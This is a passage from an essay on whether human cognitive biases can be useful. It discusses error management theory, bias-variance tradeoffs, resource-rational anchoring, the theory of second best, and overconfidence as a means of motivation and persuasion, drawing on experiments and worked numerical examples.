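Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *No error on the side of safety*, tried to measure the error directly. They played 30 students a tone that grew louder, as if approaching, or quieter, as if receding. A quarter of a second later they played a test tone, and the students said whether it matched the level at which the first tone had ended. If people hear an approaching source as nearer than it is, they should accept test tones that are slightly too loud. The students showed no such bias in any condition, and after the louder of the rising tones they were strongly biased towards test tones that were too quiet.

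A second experiment, with 32 students, added steady tones to measure any general tendency to misjudge loudness. After correcting for that tendency, Merz and colleagues found that the students judged the rising tones roughly accurately but remembered the falling ones as ending louder than they had. They also criticise Neuhoff's cable experiments for lacking such a baseline. Listeners in those experiments judged sounds 20 metres away to be about 5 metres away, whether the sounds were approaching or receding.

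Merz and colleagues suggest instead that people expect sounds to change at a certain speed, and that this expectation distorts receding sounds more because approaching ones get more attention. They haven't yet tested the second part. Their experiments measured remembered loudness over headphones, not predicted arrival times, so the earlier findings on arrival times still need an explanation. *Threat-related corticocortical connectivity elicited by rapid auditory looms* (2025) supports Neuhoff's side with brain recordings in which approaching sounds involved frontal regions that researchers associate with threat and fear. But people can treat a sound as a threat and still judge its distance correctly.

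### Cautious choices and distorted beliefs

McKay and Efferson base their objection to the whole theory on that last distinction. People can use the threshold formula to decide when to act with an accurate *p*, so it gives them no reason to get *p* wrong. For example, the woman in the grass can jump even though she knows the rustle is probably the wind.

McKay and Efferson use the actor George Clooney as an example. Suppose a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has at least a 1 percent chance of being interested. If he knows that exactly 2 percent of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98 percent of the time. He will look wildly overconfident even though his beliefs about his chances are accurate.

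They think that error management theorists have blurred the difference between believing something and acting as if it were true. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", so the jump itself would count as believing there is a snake. If the theorists claim only that people should lean towards the less harmful mistake, they are correct, but economists already had that result from expected utility theory. To say something new, the theorists have to claim that distorted beliefs are useful.

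An accurate belief is usually better than a distorted one, because people use the same belief for several decisions. A gardener who overestimates the chance of rain will carry an umbrella, which is a small inconvenience, but he will also leave his tomatoes unwatered. With an accurate forecast, he could carry the umbrella just in case and still water the tomatoes. Someone with a distorted belief may also allow for the same danger twice. If a woman triples every risk in her head and then applies the right threshold for running away, 1 percent, she will run from real risks of a third of 1 percent, where running does more harm than good.

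A distorted belief can be useful only if something prevents people from combining an accurate belief with a cautious rule. McKay and Efferson suggest that accurate beliefs might require more brain tissue than their benefits justify. If listeners can't help misjudging arrival times, they do better to guess too early than too late. Johnson and colleagues list further possibilities. People may be unable to keep track of the probabilities and harms involved, or to process them in time. A distorted belief may have worked faster, used fewer resources, or been easier to evolve from what was already there. Or selection may have reached a fairly good solution and been unable to reach a better one because the steps in between would have been worse. Anyone defending a particular false belief as useful needs to show that one of these explanations applies.

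Even showing that a belief is distorted is hard. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologists Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people search for fruit and other resources on a computer and predict after each attempt whether the next would succeed. The sequences were as random as coin flips and both mistakes cost the same, yet people predicted streaks. McKay and Efferson point out that this doesn't prove they held a false belief. No way of guessing coin flips is better than any other, so someone who knew the sequences were random could have predicted streaks without losing anything. They propose using sequences in which hits tend to follow misses, so that anyone who kept predicting streaks would lose money and a person with accurate beliefs would soon stop.

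### An experiment with both explanations

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, built a model and ran an experiment to separate the effects of present costs from those of inherited biases. In the model, people take turns choosing between two actions. Each person gets a private clue about which action is right and can see what the others chose. Efferson and colleagues could make one mistake more costly than the other, and could also make people unknowingly misread their clues in a fixed direction.

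Making one kind of mistake worse than the other changed people's choices a great deal, whatever they believed, and most of the change came while the difference was still small. Distorted reading of the clues had a more limited effect. Unless the distortion was strong, people's beliefs still usually moved towards the truth as clues and choices accumulated, though they never fully reached it. A moderate inherited bias may therefore be hard to detect in what people do.

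The experiment had 670 participants in 20 sessions at the University of Zurich. In each round, a die decided whether the hidden state was red (a one-in-three chance) or blue. Each participant received a private signal that was right 60 percent of the time, then guessed the colour. In the equal condition, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. In the unequal condition, the stakes rose to 6 francs whenever the state was red. Wrongly guessing blue therefore cost 12 francs compared with guessing correctly, and wrongly guessing red cost 6.

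The threshold formula predicts the guesses of someone who relies only on her own signal. After a red signal the chance of red is about 43 percent, and after a blue signal it is 25 percent. With equal costs the threshold is 50 percent, so she should guess blue every time, even when her signal is red. With the unequal costs it is 6/(6 + 12), or 33 percent, so she should follow her signal, and about 47 percent of her guesses will be red. The actual share of red guesses rose from 16.9 percent with equal costs to 58.8 percent with unequal costs. People guessed red more often than they ideally would have in both conditions, but the increase was roughly the right size. It also meant they made more mistakes when the state was blue, which was most of the time.

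Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger an inherited bias. Some psychologists believe that people are too ready to suspect unseen agents behind events, because overlooking a hidden enemy was once more harmful than imagining one. In half the treatments, the instructions for the red state said "we will reward you" or "we will punish you" instead of saying only that income would rise or fall. This wording, known as a prime, had no detectable effect on the guesses.

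The failure is weak evidence against the bias. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that a few words on a screen may not have been enough to trigger it, and their model implies that a mild bias would have been hard to detect. The strong effect of money is more informative. People adjust to unequal costs on the spot, even in an artificial game about colours, so a researcher who finds people favouring the less harmful mistake can't assume that the tendency evolved.

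### Signs that the explanation fits

There must be two opposite mistakes, and people must lean towards the less harmful one. This excludes some well-known biases, such as the one in the Linda problem, where it is hard to say what the cautious answer would be. We also need to estimate the harm from each mistake without relying on the bias itself, because almost anyone can think of a reason why the mistake people avoid must have been the worse one.

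The formula helps to check whether the size of the bias is reasonable. Suppose a man goes home once a week to make sure that the stove is off, which takes him ten minutes. In three years he has made about 156 trips, taking 26 hours in total, and found the stove on once. The trips were worthwhile if leaving it on all day would have been worse for him than losing those 26 hours, which seems plausible given the chance of a fire. Going back five times every morning would not seem worthwhile, because the later checks would find almost nothing that the first had missed.

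If a bias exists to avoid the worse of two mistakes, it should also shrink as the evidence improves. When the woman can see the grass more clearly, she can jump less often without running a greater risk from snakes. If she still jumps when she can plainly see a stick, the greater danger of missing a snake doesn't explain it, although a reflex that acts before she has looked properly might.

The best evidence that a bias guards against the worse mistake is that it changes when the consequences of the mistakes change. The men who rated a sister's behaviour, the unfit listeners and the players in Zurich all provide this kind of evidence, which is stronger than the mere existence of a bias in the expected direction. Where someone can safely alter the consequences, as with small bets, the bias should weaken when the two mistakes are equally bad and reverse when the mistake it favours becomes the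 worse one. A bias that evolved under past conditions may not respond this way, so its defenders need other evidence.

A final check is to ask people what they think the probability is, paying them for accuracy if possible. If the man with the stove says that it is almost certainly off, his belief needs no correction, and the only question is whether he has the costs right. If he says that it is probably on, after 155 trips on which it was off, unequal costs can't explain his belief by themselves. The next step is to look for a limit on what he can notice, remember or work out.

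## Ask whether limited data, time or memory explain the bias

A commuter tries a new route to work on four mornings. It saves her five minutes on average, but she suspects that some of this was luck and tells a colleague that it saves two or three. If she discounts all her measurements this way, her estimates will be too low on average, and a psychologist could fairly call that a bias. Her estimates may still be closer to the truth than the averages she measured.

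### Bias and variance

Suppose the route saves 2 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes from morning to morning. If many commuters each tried it for four mornings and took a plain average of the savings, their estimates would centre on 2, so the method is unbiased. But the estimates would vary widely. The variance of an average is the variance of one observation divided by the number of observations, which is 16/4 = 4. With no bias, this is also the expected squared error.

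Suppose every commuter halves her average. The answers then centre on 1 instead of 2, which adds a squared bias of 1. Halving also divides their variance by four, to 1. The expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, half what it was without the bias.

The general rule is

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is the part that no method can remove. There is none in the example so far, because the commuters are estimating a fixed average. If they were predicting the saving on the next morning, noise would add 16 to both totals, making them 20 and 18.

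With 64 mornings, the plain average has an expected squared error of 16/64 = 0.25. The halved average still has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of about 0.06, so its expected squared error is about 1.06. The two methods are equally good at 12 mornings. With more mornings, halving adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing variance.

Halving the average of four mornings is also a bet that the true saving is small. If the route really saved 10 minutes, halving would raise the expected squared error from 4 to 26. The bet is reasonable for a commuter who has tried many shortcuts and found that few saved much time.

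A bias that makes up for scarce data should therefore fade as the data accumulate. In the example, it is best to keep half of the average after 4 mornings and about 94 percent of it after 64. A commuter who still halves her average after 64 mornings is making a mistake, even though the same habit helped her in the first week.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, show the same effect by fitting curves of increasing flexibility to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves fit the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve predicted the other days best, because the most flexible ones also fit random variation in the sample. The researchers then made up temperatures for an imaginary place, so they knew the true pattern. A curve too simple to match that pattern predicted better than a very flexible curve that could have matched it exactly.

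### Take the best

"Take the best" is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts about each one, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. The rule has three steps.

1. She goes through the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right, out of the pairs in which it favours one city. If only one city has a team in 100 pairs, and that city is the larger in 80 of them, the validity is 80 percent.
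2. She stops at the first cue that is true of one city and not the other.
3. She chooses the city for which that cue is true.

She ignores the weaker cues further down the list, even if five of them favour the other city. Someone who believes people should weigh all the evidence would call this a bias.

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the take-the-best rule on 20 data sets. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They compared the rule with multiple regression, which calculates the best weight for each cue, and with tallying, which only counts the cues on each side. Each method learned from half the data and made predictions about the other half. Regression fitted the known half best but predicted the new half worst. Take-the-best predicted most accurately on average, although it used only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with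 7.7 for the other two. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences to guess the result. Experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed it would do better.

Chater and colleagues (2003) compared take the best with stronger competitors, including a neural network and a program that builds decision trees. Take the best equalled or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, and fell behind when they learned from more. We would expect this from the commuter's example. But Brighton later pointed out that they had tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take the best was ahead at every sample size.

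Take the best can still predict less accurately than a more laborious version that recalculates each cue's validity for the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. Gigerenzer and Brighton found that the laborious version predicted better in an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated to one another, while take the best predicted better in another where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible. Take the best had no bias in either environment, and almost the whole difference came from variance, which is how much a rule's answers change from sample to sample. This makes the article's subtitle, "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences", a little misleading, because bias did not explain the rule's success or failure in these two cases.

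These contests were between computer programs, and the group that invented the rule ran many of them. They show that a person who used take the best could do well, but not that people do use it, or that ignoring cues is the best response to scarce data. Gigerenzer and Brighton mention ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, much as the commuter shrank her average. It often beats ordinary regression without discarding any cues.

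The simplest way to divide savings among several funds is to put the same amount in each, which may look lazy. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared this equal split with 14 more elaborate methods on seven investment problems. The elaborate methods used ten years of past returns to choose each month's investments, but none consistently earned more than the equal split. An adviser who persuaded a client to switch from an equal split to one of these methods might therefore have made her poorer.

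Before correcting a simple habit of judgement, it makes sense to compare it with the proposed replacement on new cases, because the replacement will nearly always do better on the cases used to design it.

### Resource rationality

Shrinking an average can improve accuracy even for someone with unlimited time to think. Other biases make answers less accurate, and people may accept them because a better answer would take too long or require too much memory. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited time, memory and computation, rather than giving the ideal answer. By this standard, the best method is the one with the highest value of

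expected value of the result − expected cost of computing it,

among the methods that a human brain can carry out.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a procedure for explaining biases. The researcher states the problem and its ideal answer, then lists the mental operations available to people and how much time and memory each one takes. She works out the best method that people's limited resources allow and compares it with what they do. If the two differ, she revises her assumptions about the problem or the resources required and tries again.

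Their article includes an example from gambling, in which one of two buttons pays out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. The best strategy is to always press the better button, which wins 70 percent of the time. People tend instead to press it about 70 percent of the time, so they win only 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Vul and colleagues (2014) assumed that people decide by imagining possible outcomes and that each imagined outcome takes time. They calculated that when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining the result, it is best to imagine just one outcome and act on it. Someone who does this will press the better button about 70 percent of the time, because that is how often the imagined outcome favours it. When more is at stake, imagining more outcomes is worth the time, so people should press the better button more often, as they do in experiments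 with larger rewards.

The same reasoning applies to memory. A cook has more reason to memorise several steps at once if the recipe book is in the next room than if it is open on the counter. Howes and colleagues (2016) could predict how many items people memorised from their memory capacity, the harm from misremembering, and the time it took to look something up again. Researchers have proposed similar explanations for many other biases, including base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case.

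People don't have to do these calculations themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have mostly found good methods already, though they accept that this is less likely in new environments and for judgements that seldom matter. They also report that in one planning task, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and their choices matched the best strategy only about 55 percent of the time. In simple visual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people gather too much evidence before deciding, so a shortage of time can't fully explain their choices.

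### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an exact estimate. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people stop adjusting away from the number too soon.

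Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argue that it may be best to stop adjusting an estimate early. In their model, a person repeatedly considers a change to her current estimate and tends to accept it if the new number seems more plausible. After enough changes, it no longer matters where she started. But each change takes time, and her answer may be good enough long before then.

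A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a woman starts 40 units from the right answer, and each adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining gap. She loses 1 point for each unit of error in her final answer and 4 points for the time each adjustment takes.

| Adjustment | Gap afterwards | Points saved | Worth making? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0 | 10.0 | yes |
| 2 | 22.5 | 7.5 | yes |
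| 3 | 16.9 | 5.6 | yes |
| 4 | 12.7 | 4.2 | yes |
| 5 | 9.5 | 3.2 | no |

She should stop after four adjustments, with her estimate still about 13 units too close to where she began. Someone who started 40 units away on the other side should also stop about 13 units short, so the two would disagree by about 25 units, though neither made a bad decision. If time mattered twice as much, she should stop after one adjustment. If errors mattered twice as much instead, she should make six. In reality she doesn't know how large the gap is, so in the model she makes the number of adjustments that is best on average.

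### Whether the costs are an excuse

The table also shows how easily a theorist could excuse almost any error. If the woman stops after one adjustment, he can suppose that an adjustment loses her 9 points and call her rational. If she never adjusts, he can suppose that it loses her 11. Without other evidence of how many points an adjustment loses her, no stopping point would count against the theory.

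Bates, Sims and Jacobs make a similar complaint in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They object that researchers explain decisions by limited time, forgetting by limited memory and oversights by limited attention, without restricting what counts as a limit. They fear this will lead to "just-so" theorizing, and prefer to explain all of these by one limit, the amount of information a mind can carry.

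Lieder and Griffiths accept the danger and call revising the costs "a double-edged sword". They want researchers to measure the limits separately, for example by testing how fast people process information or how much they can hold in memory. For the woman in the example, a researcher could time a single adjustment in a different task, find out how many points a second is worth to her, and predict where she will stop before seeing any of her estimates. If an adjustment really takes time worth 4 points to her and she stops after one, she has made a mistake even by this more forgiving standard, because she loses 34 points in total when she could have lost about 29.

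Such measurements are difficult, and Lieder and Griffiths admit that researchers often have to estimate the time and effort that thinking takes from the behaviour they want to explain. In that case, they say, a model should have to predict results that nobody used to build it. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) describes a model that researchers could test this way. In this model, people who draw few mental samples before settling on a belief will repeat their previous answer in one kind of task and lean towards a supplied number in another. Researchers could use the first task to estimate how few samples a person draws, then use that estimate to predict her anchoring in the second.

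### Tests that change the cost of time

Experimenters can also set the penalties for time and error themselves. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, asked people online to predict when a man waiting at a stop would get on his bus. Participants knew the timetable and had seen ten earlier departure times. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for each unit of error. There was no time limit. In the first experiment, with 24 participants after exclusions, people chose their own starting numbers, which the researchers had to infer. In the second, with 43, each prediction followed a question about whether the man would leave before or after a given time.

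The table gives the average adjustment, as a percentage of the distance from the estimated starting number to the actual departure time.

| What cost points | Own starting number | Supplied number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither time nor errors | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| Errors only | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| Time only | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| Both | 42.5 | 32.0 |

People adjusted more when errors carried a high penalty and less when time did, as the theory predicts. But the percentages don't show how far people fell short of the ideal. The buses' delays were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have guessed too late for the early buses and too early for the late ones. Only the differences between conditions are evidence for the theory, and some of those may have a simpler cause. When participants lost points only for time, they could earn the most by clicking anywhere at once, and careless clicking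 would also look like a small adjustment.

The supplied numbers had little effect. The buses in the sample timetable were 20 minutes apart, and so were the two numbers the experimenters supplied. If people had started from those numbers and moved only 30 percent of the way to the answer, their average predictions should have differed by about 14 minutes. The averages were 10.0 and 12.1 minutes, a difference of about 2. Most participants probably started from other numbers, so the second experiment is better evidence that people respond to the cost of time than that they adjust from a supplied number.

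A newer and much larger test went against the theory. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, reported four studies with 898 participants at the end of 2025. If anchoring comes from stopping early, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor, but the studies did not confirm this. In two of them, which used a visual scale or a choice between two answers to let people respond faster, anchoring disappeared. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the early-stopping model but still think some model of adjustment is the most promising approach.

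Other ways of reducing people's mental resources have given mixed results. Epley and Gilovich reported in 2006 that people adjusted less from an anchor when they had something else to keep in mind. When Röseler and another group repeated that research in 2022, the mental load made no difference. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022) tested people who had just woken in the night, and grogginess did not increase anchoring either.

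These results weaken the account of anchoring more than they weaken resource rationality in general. It is still plausible that people give rougher estimates when they lose more by taking longer, but there is little evidence that this produces anchoring. *Pause before action* (2025) applies the same model to visual judgements and recommends a short wait before answering as an easy way to improve them. A wait may well help with those judgements, but it can't be relied on to remove the influence of a number someone has just heard.

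An investigator can try similar changes on a smaller scale. If a manager's sales forecasts stay too close to last year's figure, her employer can give her an extra hour, let her work from written notes, or pay her for accuracy. If the forecasts improve, a lack of time, memory or effort was probably part of the cause, and the employer can decide whether the improvement is worth the extra time. If they don't, that explanation becomes less likely, though she may have learned the habit in a more hurried job and kept it.

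She may also have too little data. If sales are erratic and she has only a few years of records, last year's figure could be her best guide. In that case, more time to think won't help, and pushing her to move further from that figure could make her forecasts worse. Her employer can check by comparing both her past forecasts and each previous year's figure with actual sales.

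## Ask whether the bias offsets another or influences other people

When one kind of error does more harm than another, or when data are scarce, a biased judgement can be worth having even in someone with no other faults. Other biases may be useful only because of something else, such as a second bias they offset in the same person or the impression they make on others. For example, a man who is always ten minutes late might set his watch ten minutes fast. If a friend corrected the watch without telling him, he would miss his train.

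### The theory of second best

Economists call this a problem of the second best, after a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. They considered an economy that reaches its best outcome only if several conditions hold at once, for example that every price equals the cost of producing one more unit. If one condition fails and nobody can restore it, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy, and repairing one of several failures can make things worse. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) gives the example of a cook who starts a chocolate cake and finds that she has no chocolate. She should make something else or buy a cake, rather than follow the rest of the recipe as closely as possible.

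Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theory's proof applies only to things that trade off against each other and whose values depend on one another, and that it doesn't show that moving closer to an ideal is usually a mistake. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, agrees that the problem can't arise between parts of an economy that have no effect on each other, though he knows of few such parts, if any. He still recommends making improvements one at a time, using evidence and judgement about the particular case.

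Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, applied the theory to cognitive biases. He imagines a friend who keeps overestimating how well he will do in exams and business ventures. Correcting the friend's overconfidence may leave him worse off if other biases affect the same decisions. Besharov takes a possible example, saving for retirement, from the economist Matthew Rabin. People who care too little about the future save too little, but if they also overestimate how much they will need in retirement, they may save roughly the right amount. An adviser who corrected only the estimate would then leave them poorer in old age.

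### An example with two biases

Suppose a woman is deciding how much effort, *e*, to put into a grant application. The effort brings a later benefit of *e* and costs her *e*²/2 now, so its true value is

*e* − *e*²/2.

This is highest when *e* is 1, where the application is worth 0.50 to her.

She has two biases. Present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present, makes her multiply the later benefit by 0.7 when she sits down to work. Overconfidence makes her think her effort will achieve 1/0.7 (about 1.43) times as much as it will. If *k* is the product of all such multipliers, she chooses the effort that maximises *ke* − *e*²/2, which is *e* = *k*.

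| Biases | Effort | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present bias and overconfidence | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Present bias only | 0.70 | 0.455 |
| Overconfidence only | 1.43 | 0.408 |
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.500 |

With both biases, she makes the same choice as someone with neither. A friend who cures only her overconfidence reduces the value of her work by 9 percent. Curing only her present bias is worse, because she then works far too hard on an application she expects too much from.

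Her overconfidence can help even if it doesn't exactly cancel her present bias. If it multiplies the benefit by less than about 1.86, she does better with both biases than with present bias alone. Above that, it pushes her effort past 1.3, and curing it helps even if her present bias remains.

The result is different if both biases lower her effort. Suppose she is underconfident and expects her effort to achieve only 0.8 times what it will. Together with present bias, this gives an effort of 0.56, worth 0.403. Correcting only the underconfidence raises the value to 0.455, and correcting only the present bias raises it to 0.48. Either correction helps by itself, so she can start with either one.

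*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) describes two biases that add up in this way. In its model, a man stubbornly underestimates his own present bias and blames its effects on other things. He therefore acts with more present bias than someone who knows he has it. His flattering view of himself doesn't offset his present bias, so the theory of second best gives no reason to protect it.

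Curing every known bias may not be safe either. Suppose the woman's overconfidence multiplier is only 1.2, and guilt about slacking raises her effort by another fifth. With present bias, she works 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.01, times the right amount. A friend who cures the present bias and the overconfidence but doesn't know about the guilt leaves her working 1.2 times the right amount, and the value falls from 0.50 to 0.48. Lawson (2022), in *The Epistemology of Second Best*, compares this kind of problem to a pond churned up by four jackhammers. Removing all four leaves the water smooth, but removing one may make it rougher if its waves were cancelling some of the others.

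These examples show that biases can offset each other, not that they usually do. Two biases picked at random might just as easily reinforce each other. Besharov suggests that selection may act on the quality of people's decisions, which is a reason to expect biases to offset each other more often than they would by chance. The woman finds out whether she won the grant and how tired she is, but gets no separate feedback on each of her biases. She could learn to work about the right amount for the wrong reasons. But someone who saves for retirement once in a lifetime has little chance to learn this way.

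### Confidence in place of willpower

Researchers have proposed several explanations of this kind for overconfidence. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, argue that it can make up for weak willpower. Suppose a task takes effort worth 60 points now and brings 100 points later if it succeeds. The task is worth trying if the chance of success is above 60 percent. But someone who values the later reward at only 75 points when it is time to start will try only if she thinks the chance is above 80 percent.

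If her true chance is 70 percent and she knows it, she will give up a task worth doing, but if she believes it is 85 percent, she will rightly go ahead. The same belief would harm her if her true chance were 50 percent. Overconfidence therefore helps her only when her true chance is between 60 and 80 percent, a range that widens as willpower gets weaker.

Bénabou and Tirole doubt that evolution simply made people optimistic. Overconfidence varies from task to task, and many people are underconfident. People also go to great lengths to protect their self-image, for example by dwelling on praise and avoiding reminders of failure. But most people at least partly know that they do this, so they can't take their good opinion of themselves at face value. Likewise, once the man with the fast watch remembers that it is fast, he allows for the extra ten minutes.

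In another version of the grant example, the woman still has present bias, but her talent multiplies the benefit of her effort and is equally likely to be 1.4 or 0.6. If she accepts the truth about her talent, she chooses an effort of 0.98 when her talent is high, which is worth 0.892, and 0.42 when it is low, which is worth 0.164. The average is 0.528.

Now suppose she always forgets bad news about her talent, and knows that she does. She can't learn anything from remembering no bad news, so she assumes her talent is average and chooses an effort of 0.7 whether or not she is talented. If she is untalented, this effort is worth 0.175, slightly better than before. If she is talented, it is worth only 0.735, because she no longer trusts the good news. The average falls to 0.455.

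Bénabou and Tirole prove that when payoffs have this form, self-deception always does more harm than good to people who understand what they are doing. With other payoffs, it can help when tasks are very hard and willpower is weak, as long as self-doubt seldom stops people after genuinely good news. The overconfident woman in the table benefited because she never suspected she was overconfident. Bénabou and Tirole think people this naive are even less realistic than people who reason perfectly about their own memories.

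Confidence can also reduce effort. A student who is sure of passing an exam may stop revising, since a pass is all she needs. Her overconfidence then adds to the effect of her present bias, even if it keeps her working on a long, uncertain project.

### Claiming what a rival might give up

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, propose a benefit of overconfidence unrelated to willpower. Two market traders might both want a pitch worth £30. If only one claims it, she gets it for free. If both do, they quarrel, which costs each £10, and the stronger trader gets the pitch. She gains £20 overall, and the weaker trader loses £10. Each trader claims the pitch if she thinks she is stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly.

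A trader with an accurate view of herself will sometimes overestimate her rival and walk away from a pitch she would have won. An overconfident trader makes this mistake less often, and she also gets some pitches that stronger rivals were too cautious to claim. But she gets into more quarrels and loses some of them, so her overconfidence helps her only if the pitch is valuable enough compared with the harm from a quarrel.

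In the simplest version of Johnson and Fowler's model, each individual misjudges its rival by a fixed amount, too high or too low with equal probability. Overconfidence is then the only stable outcome if the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of conflict. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the threshold is about 0.7, and below it the population becomes underconfident. The traders' ratio of prize to cost is 3, which favours overconfidence. If a quarrel cost £60, the ratio would be 0.5, and with normally distributed errors they would do better to underrate themselves.

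The argument depends on uncertainty about rivals. If everyone could see who was stronger, the weaker individual would give way, and nobody would fight. The more uncertain the individuals are, the larger the best bias becomes, whether the ratio favours overconfidence or underconfidence. The threshold for overconfidence falls to about 0.45 if a fight harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser. Rivals in the model can't see how confident anyone is, so overconfidence can't work as a bluff.

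McKay and Efferson's distinction between beliefs and choices matters here too. A trader who overrates her strength by two points, and claims whenever she feels stronger, behaves exactly like a trader who judges her strength accurately and claims unless she seems to be at least two points weaker. Johnson and Fowler suggest that overrating oneself may be quicker or easier than working out when a risk is worth taking. They may be right, but their model can't show it because they assumed that individuals claim only when they feel stronger. They also accept that the bias may now do harm where the losses from conflict have grown relative to the prize, as perhaps in war.

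### Persuading other people

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that conscious liars can give themselves away and that lying takes mental effort. Someone who believes his own exaggerations avoids both problems. This explanation does require a false belief. A man who knows the truth and merely acts confident might do just as well in the market, but an interviewer might notice that he is pretending.

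Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the idea on 288 people in Munich. Participants had ten minutes to solve 15 pattern puzzles from an intelligence test, and the experimenters ranked them within groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had come in the top two. Before any interviews, all 288 privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers.

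Those who expected to persuade someone put the chance at 62.0 percent on average, and the others put it at 57.8 percent. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant without one very pessimistic person in the second group. But a replication with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8 percent against 54.4 percent.

Half of the participants were in the top two, so accurate answers would have averaged 50 percent. In the first experiment, the answers of people with nobody to persuade averaged 7.8 points too high, and the prospect of persuading someone added only 4.2 points. In the repeat, the figures were 4.4 and 6.4. Persuasion therefore seems to explain only part of people's overconfidence, unless the rest also comes from often having to impress others in everyday life.

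Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Before the interviews, the computer gave each contestant a hint about her result that was right three times out of four. Some contestants became more or less confident by luck, so the experimenters could separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Each contestant then met four interviewers and told each one, in one sentence, how likely she thought it was that she had come in the top two.

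For each extra percentage point of a contestant's private confidence, the interviewers' estimates rose by about 0.32 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.57. About half of the effect came from the number the contestant stated, and the rest presumably came from her manner. At this rate, the 4.2 points of extra confidence would raise an interviewer's estimate by 1.3 points, which would matter only in a close contest. Contestants' confidence didn't seem to sway the interviewers who had read a short guide to spotting lies, but this result is hard to interpret because nearly all of their contestants happened to get accurate hints.

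A second group, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), found a similar pattern. In their experiments, people who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more, searched for information in ways likely to flatter them, and became more persuasive as their confidence rose. The group included von Hippel and Lionel Page, who had already argued for theories of this kind, so a replication by sceptics would be useful. Soldà also describes work by Gary Charness and others, who found that people claimed more confidence when this would deter a competitor. That is weaker evidence of self-deception, because people can claim confidence they don't feel.

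### Who pays for overconfidence

There is also evidence that overconfidence is harmful. In the 2017 version of their paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele cite studies in which it led financial traders to lose money, chief executives to make more mergers that destroyed value, and entrepreneurs to invest in poorer projects. They also cite studies linking it to bad forecasts, worse results in bargaining, and too many people entering competitions.

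These losses don't refute the proposed benefits, because the two may arise in different situations. The case for correcting overconfidence is strong for a trader who works alone. He has nobody to persuade, and his confidence doesn't raise share prices. He probably doesn't need more motivation either, since overconfident investors are more likely to trade too much than too little.

The chief executive's confidence, by contrast, may have helped her get the job, while the shareholders bear most of the loss from a bad merger. A study that Schwardmann and van der Weele cite found that optimistic business students got jobs more easily and were promoted faster. This is only a correlation, and optimists may have other attractive qualities, but it is consistent with overconfidence helping the people who have it and harming those who rely on them.

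Contestants in the Munich experiment also gained at one another's expense. Each interviewer could place only two of the four contestants at the top, so a contestant who gained by seeming more confident took another's place. If all four had become equally more persuasive, none would have won more often. The interviewers were paid for accurate estimates, so they earned less when they trusted contestants whose hints were merely lucky. In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfident claimants also gain partly at their rivals' expense, and there is more conflict when prizes are more valuable. But overconfidence that helps someone finish worthwhile work need not harm anyone else.

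An employer can therefore have good reason to counteract a bias that benefits the person who has it. When hiring, she could give more weight to work samples than to how confident candidates seem. That would reduce the advantage of overconfidence without requiring candidates to change.
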